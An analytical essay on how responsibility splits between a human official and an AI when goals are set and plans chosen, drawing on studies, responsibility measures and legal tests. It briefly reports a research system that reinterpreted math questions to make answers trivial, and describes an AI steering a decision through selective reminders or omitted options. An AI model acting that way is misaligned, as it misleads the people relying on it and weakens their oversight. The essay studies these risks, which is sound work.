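"Reduce road deaths" and "reduce deaths per mile driven" are different goals, although they sound alike, and they can favor different projects. Suppose a city is choosing between a ring road and better buses. The ring road would make driving easier, so people would drive more. Better buses would replace many of the safer car journeys and leave the more dangerous ones.

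| | Miles driven | Deaths | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 billion | 30 | 15 |
| Ring road | 2.4 billion | 33 | 13.75 |
| Better buses | 1.6 billion | 26 | 16.25 |

The ring road lowers the death rate, which is the second goal, even though three more people die each year. The buses save four lives but raise the death rate. If the official asks an AI to "make our roads safer", it could reasonably use either measure of safety, and it might rank the plans very differently than she would.

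The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought that finding a problem was a skill in its own right. In a study they described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), they asked 31 art students to choose from 27 objects on a table, arrange their choices on a second table and draw them. Some students picked a few objects and began drawing. Others handled many objects, examined them closely and kept changing the arrangement. Judges tended to find the second group's drawings more original, and its members also tended to be more successful as artists several years later. The sample was small, and planning a road is different from drawing a still life. But the students seem to have worked out what to draw partly by handling the objects, and an official who has an AI read all 400 documents has much less direct contact with the material.

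Companies face a similar task when they turn an aim into something a program can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp hoped to keep its dealers by improving the "quality" of these leads. Its idea of a good lead changed as the project went on:

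1. A good lead brings the dealer business.
2. A good lead is someone whom that particular dealer would finance.
3. Few dealers shared their decisions, so a good lead became someone with a high credit score.
4. The scores came in ranges that didn't line up, so a good lead became someone with a score above 500, which market analysis suggested was an important threshold.

CarCorp had even approximate scores for only about 10% of its leads, and many of those scores fell between 476 and 525, a range that spans the threshold. Within that range, its models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

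Each step made sense given the data. But a person with a score of 480 whom one dealer would gladly have financed is a good lead by the second definition and a bad one by the fourth. Apparently nobody chose to give up on such people. Passi and Barocas argue that teams change their objectives to fit the process as well as changing the process to fit their objectives. CarCorp's staff did this through months of discussion, so the problem is older than AI agents. But an agent could go through all four steps in a minute and mention only the last.

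Even a precise goal can leave an AI room to reinterpret the question. The Decoder reports that a Google DeepMind research system from early 2026 gave 63 mathematically correct answers out of 200, but only 13 answered the question asked. In the other 50, the system reinterpreted the question in a way that made the answer trivial. Mathematicians can spot a trivial answer, but the official might not notice that the AI chose a convenient reading of "dangerous roads".

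### Objectives that people forget

The official could write a fuller statement of what she wants before the AI starts, but people are bad at listing their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives they considered relevant on a master list of 28, and matched these to the ones they had written. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, of which an average of only 6.0 were on their own lists.

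People forgot objectives that mattered to them. In a second study, 63 students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. 35% had missed the objective they now ranked first. In a third study, 28 students about to choose a summer internship had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, but still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of themselves.

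Executives did no better. When Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of a new software company, each mentioned on average 14 of the 39 objectives the group later agreed on.

Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that these gaps lead to worse decisions. A student who forgets to write "near my family" may well remember it when a firm 2,000 miles away offers her a job. But the official is less likely to remember a goal she left out if an AI uses her written list to screen the plans, because she may never see the plan that would have reminded her.

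An AI could also suggest objectives. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared lists from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with lists that decision analysts had published for six problems, such as how to evacuate large buildings. They scored the AI's lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. Individual objectives scored well, with medians of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but the lists as a whole scored badly, with 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Both evacuation lists had 20 objectives, yet neither covered the risks to rescuers.

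Simon and Siebert did the scoring themselves, although people who had written the original lists reviewed it. They also used a small model that is now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even so, Keeney, who had published the experts' objectives for evacuation, thought the AI's lists were "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a serious analysis.

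The AI's main fault was to mix up means and ends, even after explicit instructions not to. This sounds like a technicality, but it can change a decision. In the earlier scoring example, lower speed limits got 9 for lives saved and 3 for journey times, while rebuilt junctions got 6 and 8. With equal weights, the junctions won by 7 to 6. Suppose the AI adds "reduce average speed" as a third objective, on which speed limits score 9 and junctions 4:

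speed limits = (9 + 3 + 9) / 3 = 7

rebuilt junctions = (6 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 6

Under the new objective, the speed limits rank first. If the official cares about speed only because it kills people, that objective counts lives twice. She might approve it without further thought, since she does want drivers to slow down.

The model did better when Simon and Siebert gave it a set of thinking techniques and then criticized its first attempt. It produced only six objectives for each of two problems, and these overlapped much less. But the criticism had to come from someone who already knew what a good list looks like.

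### Revealing a goal or supplying one

Suppose the AI suggests the goal "protect children walking to school" and the official replies, "Of course." If the suggestion reminded her of a goal she already had, she can still say that the goals behind the decision came from her. But if it gave her a new goal, she and the AI both set the goals.

The business students did not accept everything they saw, since they left about half of each master list unticked. In the internship study, Bond and colleagues also added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and its average rating was only 2.9. This is some evidence that the lists revealed goals the students already had. But the researchers added only one such objective, expected it to seem unimportant, and compared it with objectives the students had already ticked. A harder test would use several invented objectives that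 sound attractive.

When an AI reminds the official of a goal, it is clearer that she already had the goal if it explains something else about her. Perhaps she once campaigned for a crossing outside a school, or would have objected to any plan that put schoolchildren at risk. If the only sign of the goal is that she agreed when the AI mentioned it, the AI may well have supplied it. Many cases fall in between. For example, she might always have cared vaguely about fairness between rich and poor districts, and the AI might turn this into a definite objective with a weight of 0.2. She could come to endorse a goal that the AI supplied, and on several accounts that would make it hers. But she couldn't argue that the decision was hers on the grounds that the goal came from her.

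An AI can also steer someone by choosing which of her own goals to remind her of. If the official has 15 objectives and the AI mentions only the three that favour speed limits, the reminders push her towards speed limits even though each one is accurate.

One way to reduce this risk is to prompt people without giving them the answers. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Sample objectives helped less. An AI could similarly tell the official that she had written nothing about people who don't drive, and leave her to work out what she wants for them. Simon and Siebert recommend that people make their own list before they see the AI's, so that the AI's list doesn't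 anchor them.

### Who proposed and who chose

Two studies from 2026 measured how people and AI divide such work. *Atria Dawn* analysed records of its own project, and Anthropic analysed programming sessions with Claude Code.

| | Atria Dawn | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 769 task records from 56 people | About 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people |
| Who attributed the decisions | The participants | A language model that read the transcripts |
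| What to do | AI proposed 16.9% of goals; people made 93.4% of final choices | People made about 70% of planning decisions |
| How to do it | AI proposed 55.4% of methods; people made 85.5% of final choices | People made about 20% of execution decisions |

The rows only roughly match. Anthropic counts choosing an approach as planning, while the Atria Dawn team would probably call it a method. Anthropic's model also had to assign each decision to either the user or Claude, so its figures can't show how often the AI proposed something and a person selected it. The 55.4% for methods at Atria Dawn counts only methods that AI proposed and a person selected. Adding those that AI both proposed and chose gives 64.6%. The 16.9% for goals probably also leaves out those that AI both proposed and chose, which would bring it to about 23%.

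The figures still support the defence. People kept far more control over what to do than over how to do it. At Atria Dawn, they chose the final goal in 95.4% of the tasks they said they could not have done without AI. Most of the AI's proposals there were variations within a direction a researcher had already set.

But each method has weaknesses. The Atria Dawn figures rely on people describing their own work, and the farming trial showed that analysts can remember their choices accurately without mentioning who influenced them. Anthropic used a model to list the "meaningful decisions" in each transcript, sort them and identify who made each one. Anthropic accepts that such classifications are hard to validate, partly because the sessions can be too long and complex for people to label reliably. A simple percentage also gives abandoning a product the same weight as choosing which tests to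 run.

Neither study could detect goals that an AI had shaped earlier. A programmer might ask a chatbot on Monday what her company should build, and on Tuesday type its suggestion into Claude Code as her own request. The transcript would show a user who set the goal. If people make 70% of planning decisions and a third of those began as an AI's suggestion the week before, then:

share that began with people = 0.70 × 2/3 ≈ 47%

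The study would still report 70%. Similarly, a researcher at Atria Dawn could truthfully say she had proposed a goal even if she got the idea from an AI's report on the previous experiment. Kim and colleagues' distinction between direct and indirect contributions would help only if someone had kept a record of the earlier conversation.

### A mathematician and his agents

A recent proof shows in more detail how setting a goal and pursuing it can interact. Every whole number greater than 1 splits into primes in only one way, but this isn't true in some larger number systems. If one allows √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits any further. The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average.

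In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one of Cohen and Lenstra's predictions, that the 5-torsion part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2 in one family of number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the lab, a team of AI agents called Cogentic made the discoveries under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

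新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the agents first found an upper limit on the average that grew very slowly, and then a constant one. The researchers pushed them towards the exact value, which the agents proved was 2. Only then had Pagano understood enough of the work to see the main idea. He turned it into a general method and gave the agents new problems to try it on. They produced a new proof of a theorem from 1971 and the main result of a second paper.

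Neither Pagano nor the agents set the original goal, which was 42 years old. His team's guidance was important because the fixed limit was already a major result, and they could have stopped there. Other projects have managed without such guidance. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that a week earlier Google Research had released six papers that Cogentic produced from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician taking part. In mathematics, a problem statement can specify exactly what would count as success, whereas a goal such as "reduce road deaths" is far less specific.

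Pagano's later goals are more relevant to the official's case. He chose them, but he could not have formed them before he read the agents' proof, because they depended on its method.

### When means change the ends

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the philosopher John Dewey argued that people normally form goals while working out how to reach them, rather than fixing an end first and then looking for means. They start with some difficulty and form an *end-in-view*, a provisional idea of what would resolve it. They revise this idea as they learn what the means require and what else those means would bring about.

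Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners scorch their fingers touching the pigs, lick their fingers and enjoy the taste. From then on they build houses, shut pigs inside and burn the houses down. Dewey argued that if people could value an end without considering the means, there would be nothing absurd about this.

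If he was right, the official can't simply choose the goals and leave the means to the AI. Suppose she wants to halve the city's 30 deaths. The AI reports that the first ten lives would cost £1 million each to save and the next five £20 million each. She decides to save ten and spend the rest of the money on ambulances. That is a sensible revision, but it depends on the AI's figures. She might have kept her original goal if the AI had found a cheaper way to save the other five, or if it had told her nothing about costs.

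The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) warns that people may stay in the "approval loop" while disappearing from the "framing loop". This opinion piece, which has no data of its own on the question, urges leaders to frame a problem before AI narrows the possibilities. That is good advice, but on Dewey's view it protects only the first version of the goal from AI's influence, because people keep framing a problem for as long as they work on it.

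The official still wants fewer deaths, but that goal is too broad to settle whether to build a ring road or run more buses. A better argument that setting the goal is enough is that people have always revised their goals in light of what their advisers found. Pagano's new problems were hardly less his own because a proof by AI agents had suggested them. He understood the method and could see why the problems were worth trying. At CarCorp, by contrast, the aim changed because some data was easier to get. When the project failed, one business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart rather than the difficulty of defining a good lead.

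Goals also change without AI, so a record of changing goals wouldn't settle whether AI takes over part of setting them. An experiment could follow officials for several months and randomly assign each of them one of two AI systems. One system would be better at finding plans that use cameras, which reduce residents' privacy, and the other would be better at redesigning streets. Every month the officials would say how much weight they gave to privacy.

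drift due to the AI = change in the weight with the camera system − change with the street-design system

If the average weight fell from 0.30 to 0.18 with the camera system and from 0.30 to 0.27 with the other system, the drift would be −0.09. Comparing human engineers with different specialities in the same way would show whether AI has more effect than ordinary advisers.

At the end, each official would see her original goals and the best plans from the other system, and could change her weights again. If the weights had drifted little, setting the goals at the start would be nearly enough. If they had drifted a lot and the officials stood by their new weights, the officials would mostly have learned from the means, as Dewey expected. But if many wanted their old weights back, they would have been choosing plans by goals they hadn't set and, on reflection, didn't want.

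## Tests of who made a joint decision

A council or a court usually wants to know who made a particular decision. A study that followed many officials for months could show that people's goals tend to shift with the AI they use, but not whether a particular official's plan for her city was her own. Four tests can help determine that.

| Test | Method | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Lean swap | Make the AI favour a different option | Whether the choice depends on what the AI favours |
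| Person swap | Give the same AI output to someone else | Whether the choice depends on who makes it |
| Reasons test | Ask for a reason that the AI did not supply | Whether the person has grounds of her own |
| Disclosure test | Reveal what the AI favoured and left out, then let the person choose again | Whether she stands by the choice |

### Swapping the lean and the person

The farming trial was a lean swap, since a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each analyst. The method can also work on one person if she makes many similar decisions. Suppose the official must choose between speed limits and rebuilt junctions in 20 districts, and a coin flip determines which one the AI favours in each. If she ignored the AI, she would agree with it in about ten districts. Agreement in 17 or more would happen by chance less than once in 700 attempts, so it would be good evidence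 that she was following the AI.

A test like this must put the same official in both conditions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that keep each person in one condition from trials that randomize every task separately. Randomizing every task reveals more about an individual, but what the official sees in one task can affect the next. If the AI argues well for junctions in the first district, she may remember that argument in the second, where the AI favours speed limits. The test would then understate the AI's influence.

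A lean swap also can't detect omissions, such as the missing parking plans. To detect those, someone would have to swap the official's list for one that includes a parking plan.

In a person swap, the city could give the same summary and four plans to five other officials. If they chose different plans, the outcome would depend on who was choosing. If all five chose speed limits, the plan might be so good that any sensible person would choose it, or they might be choosing whichever plan was listed first. Repeating the test with junctions listed first would show which explanation was right.

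A person can make a decision even if others in their place would have made the same one. Any competent judge would acquit a defendant who was in prison when the crime took place, but the judge who hears the case still decides it. So testing whether a different person would have chosen differently is most useful when reasonable people would disagree, as they would about how much delay a saved life is worth.

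### Asking for reasons

If the official can give a reason for her choice that appears nowhere in the AI's output, such as a conversation with a bus driver, she has probably done some thinking of her own. But people can also invent reasons afterwards. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six actions, and an AI made all six, four, two or only one of them selectable. Even participants who had only one action to select could give reasons for what they did.

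Failing the test isn't conclusive either. A thorough AI might mention every good reason for a plan, and it would be unreasonable to expect the official to think of another. As with the farming analysts, it is better to change one of the facts. If she says she chose speed limits because children cross a certain road to get to school, we can tell her that the school is about to close and see whether she reconsiders.

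### Disclosing the influence

In a disclosure test, the official learns which plan the AI favoured, why, and what it left out, and then chooses again. This is a practical version of Christman's test and gives her the knowledge she would need to close Zeiser's attributability gap.

People may stand by a choice simply because they have already made it, so the test needs a comparison group that knew everything from the start, like the officials with the complete summary in the proposed test of omissions. That makes the test hard to use on one official who has already announced her plan. Disclosure can also make people too suspicious. Someone who learns that an AI was steering her might reject a good plan out of annoyance.

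### Putting a number on the person's share

Some measures depend only on whether a person could have changed the outcome. One gives each party a responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made a difference. If a committee of five votes 3–2, each member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each gets 1. If it votes 5–0, two others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each gets 1/3. The official gets 1, because a different signature would have meant a different plan. But the AI also gets 1 if a different shortlist would have done the same, so the measure doesn't divide the decision between them.

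Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, criticize that measure because it looks back at a single known outcome. They propose one that averages over many decisions. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has none. The person's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation did, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

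person's share = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)

The person's share is 0 if the automation always determines the outcome, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on the automation at all.

Douer and Meyer applied this to a weapon that labels objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to fire. In their main example, the operator's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling the two apart, although she always had the final word. It made no difference whether the weapon waited for her approval or fired unless she stopped it, at least when Douer and Meyer ignored the time she had to react. When the machine was three times as good as the operator, her share was under 10% if it weighed each kind of mistake as she did, but 40–50% if its weighting was very different from hers. An operator has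 good reason to follow a machine less if she thinks it labels objects as targets too readily.

We can apply the same formula to the farming trial, in which analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Suppose the two options were equally popular overall, so the choice began with 1 bit of uncertainty:

uncertainty left = −0.86 × log₂ 0.86 − 0.14 × log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.58 bits

analyst's share = 0.58 / 1 = 58%

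This is an original calculation, which neither Douer and Meyer nor the trial's researchers made. The result is surprisingly high for people who usually chose what a coin flip had assigned the agent to argue for. One reason is that entropy falls slowly as agreement rises, so the analysts would have had to follow the agent almost 99% of the time for their share to drop to 10%. A simpler calculation gives the analysts a much smaller share, 28%. It assumes that 72% of the choices followed the coin and the other 28% ignored it. Half of that 28% would match the coin by luck, so 86% of all choices would match it.

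More seriously, the formula counts random noise as the person's contribution. Douer and Meyer assume that there is no noise inside the system, so they can attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. But people misread things, get tired and click the wrong button. An analyst who ignored the agent and tossed a coin instead would get a share of 100%.

The formula can also fail to credit careful judgment. Suppose an official studies every shortlist and always picks the plan that saves the most lives. Anyone who has read the list can predict her choice, so her share is 0, the same as if she had signed the top plan without reading it.

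A person swap can separate some of the judgment from the noise. Suppose half of the analysts come to the task preferring each option. They accept the agent's option 98% of the time when it matches their earlier preference and 74% of the time when it doesn't, which averages 86%. Knowing their preferences as well as the agent's lean reduces the remaining uncertainty:

knowing only the lean: 0.58 bits left

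knowing the lean and the analyst's preference: (0.14 + 0.83) / 2 ≈ 0.48 bits left

The analysts' preferences therefore account for only 0.10 bits, or 10% of the choice. The other 48 percentage points of their supposed 58% share might be noise or judgments they formed during the task. The 10% figure is still more useful than the 58% figure because it shows how much of that share we can trace to something the analysts thought. It would miss any values they all had in common.

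### Three legal tests

Courts and government offices have had to answer similar questions, though for their own purposes. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained its methods in general terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

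European law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ, the loan applicant, could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

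This outcome rests on a factual finding about what banks do with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same score might count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. The finding is also weaker evidence of who decided than a lean swap, because a bank that examined every applicant independently might also reject almost everyone with a low score if the scores were accurate.

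US patent law has a stricter test, because an inventor must have *conceived* the invention. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) requires the inventor to have a specific and settled solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan", and to be able to describe it in detail. The guidance treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and lets inventors use ideas from elsewhere. But it gives little direction on cases where the AI produces the whole solution and a person merely understands it. The rule for new plants suggests that understanding the solution wouldn't be enough, since an inventor must have helped to create the plant as well as recognized that it was unique.

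Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so the test is control over the expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control with current technology. It relies partly on older cases in which one person had another carry out the work. A charity that commissioned a sculpture couldn't become its joint author just by giving the sculptor detailed suggestions. But a man who told a printer exactly how to prepare a collection of maps was their author, because the printer only carried out his instructions.

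The Office also reports a dispute like the one over the official's final choice. Some people told it that users become authors by deciding to accept what an AI has produced. A court long ago suggested something similar, that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that if he walked into a shop wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and found one, he wouldn't be the artist. However, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) confirms that people can get protection for creatively arranging or modifying an AI's output.

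Later cases have not settled how much control is enough. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's claim to copyright in a picture his AI made by itself. According to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, this left in place rulings that a work needs meaningful human involvement. Jason Allen's case is harder. He won an art competition with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney, and Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use* reports that he said he entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts the AI generated.

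Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* explains. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and that Midjourney made the expressive choices. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

Patents and copyright are imperfect guides to the official's case because they reward people for originating something. A person can decide without originating anything, as a judge does when she chooses between remedies the two sides have proposed. The SCHUFA ruling is closer because it concerns how much one party's output determines what another does. It wouldn't apply directly to a road plan, which isn't based on one person's data, but a city could use the same test.

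### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons have produced a different standard, *meaningful human control*. Simply requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't guarantee it, because she may have no way of checking what the machine tells her. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018, which *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, summarizes:

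1. *Tracking*: the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person connected to the system's behaviour understands its abilities, its limitations and its likely effects.

If the official thinks that danger to children should outweigh everything else, tracking requires that evidence of such danger change the shortlist. Tracing requires that someone, perhaps a city engineer, know that the system drops parking plans and understand the consequences. Neither condition requires her to spend long on the final choice, so an AI that followed her priorities perfectly could satisfy tracking even if she signed in ten seconds. The standard is therefore a better guide to whether people control the system than to whether this official judged the plan.

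The conference paper also reports two experiments on blame, in which a total of 780 participants read about a hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. In the first experiment, people judged the nurse much the same whether she had to approve each of the AI's decisions or only step in when necessary, but very differently when she had no part in the process. In the second, the researchers also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. Failure to meet them shifted blame towards the hospital's IT staff and board, but did not significantly change how much blame the nurse received.

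People may therefore keep blaming the person closest to the decision, even when the system made it hard for that person to do better. That would give an official good reason to worry about approving an AI's plans, but it doesn't show that the blame is fair. The cases were also brief and fictional, and participants might have been kinder to a nurse they had met.

People's own sense of responsibility is no more reliable. In the drone experiment, participants with only one action to select felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, but those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering fake choices. A shortlist with one good plan and three terrible ones might leave the official feeling fully responsible.

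### The official's results

In the earlier example, one official approves the top plan in ten seconds and another questions the list for a day. Suppose the hurried official would have signed whichever plan came first. When she learns about the parking rule a week later, she says she is happy with speed limits anyway. The careful official would have chosen speed limits regardless of the order, and she has already compared them with two of the missing plans.

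*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026), a framework for studying education software, places authority over a decision with whoever can initiate, veto or override it. Both officials can do all three, so their formal authority is the same. The framework also requires researchers to record which options people have and how the system presents those options, because students can look self-directed even when software tightly limits what they can do.

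| Test | Ten seconds | A day |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to veto or override | Passes | Passes |
| 1 / (N + 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Lean swap | Fails, because she would sign any top plan | Passes |
| Person swap | Fails if other officials would also sign the top plan | Passes if officials with other priorities would choose differently |
| Reasons test | Fails, because she can cite only the ranking | Passes |
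| Disclosure test | Passes | Passes |
| Douer and Meyer's share | 0 | Above 0 if she uses knowledge the AI lacks, such as what a bus driver told her |
| SCHUFA test, by analogy | The AI's ranking is the decision | The choice is the decision |
| Conception (patents) | Fails, because she had only a general goal | Doubtful, because she can describe the plan but the AI devised it |
| Control over expression (copyright) | Fails | Fails, unless she substantially rewrote the plan |
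| Tracking | Fails if she thinks lives matter more than parking | Passes, because the AI restored plans when she asked |
| Tracing | Passes only if somebody else understands the system | Passes if she has learned enough about it |

The hurried official passes the tests of authority because they depend on what she could have done, and she could have refused the plan. She fails the lean swap because that test depends on what she would have done. The results are compatible because she had control but didn't use it, which is a common reason for blaming people.

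Her passing the disclosure test is more puzzling, because she had already failed the lean swap. We can find out what her approval means by imagining that the AI had put junctions first and then disclosed its influence. If she would have been equally happy with junctions, her values left the choice open and the AI settled it. If she would have wanted to switch to speed limits, they do suit her values better, and she was lucky that the AI ranked them first. Either way, her values did not guide her when she signed, although she can still adopt the plan as her own afterwards.

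The legal tests differ because they serve different people. The SCHUFA ruling treats an automated score as a decision so that a rejected borrower can demand an explanation from the company that has one. American patent law treats AI as a tool because only a human can be an inventor, and the patent office needs to know which human to name. If both tests applied to the same road plan, the AI could count as having made a decision under the first and as a tool under the second.

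The careful official does badly only on the patent and copyright tests, which concern where the plan came from. She didn't devise it or write it, but she could still decide on it, as the judge does when choosing between remedies.
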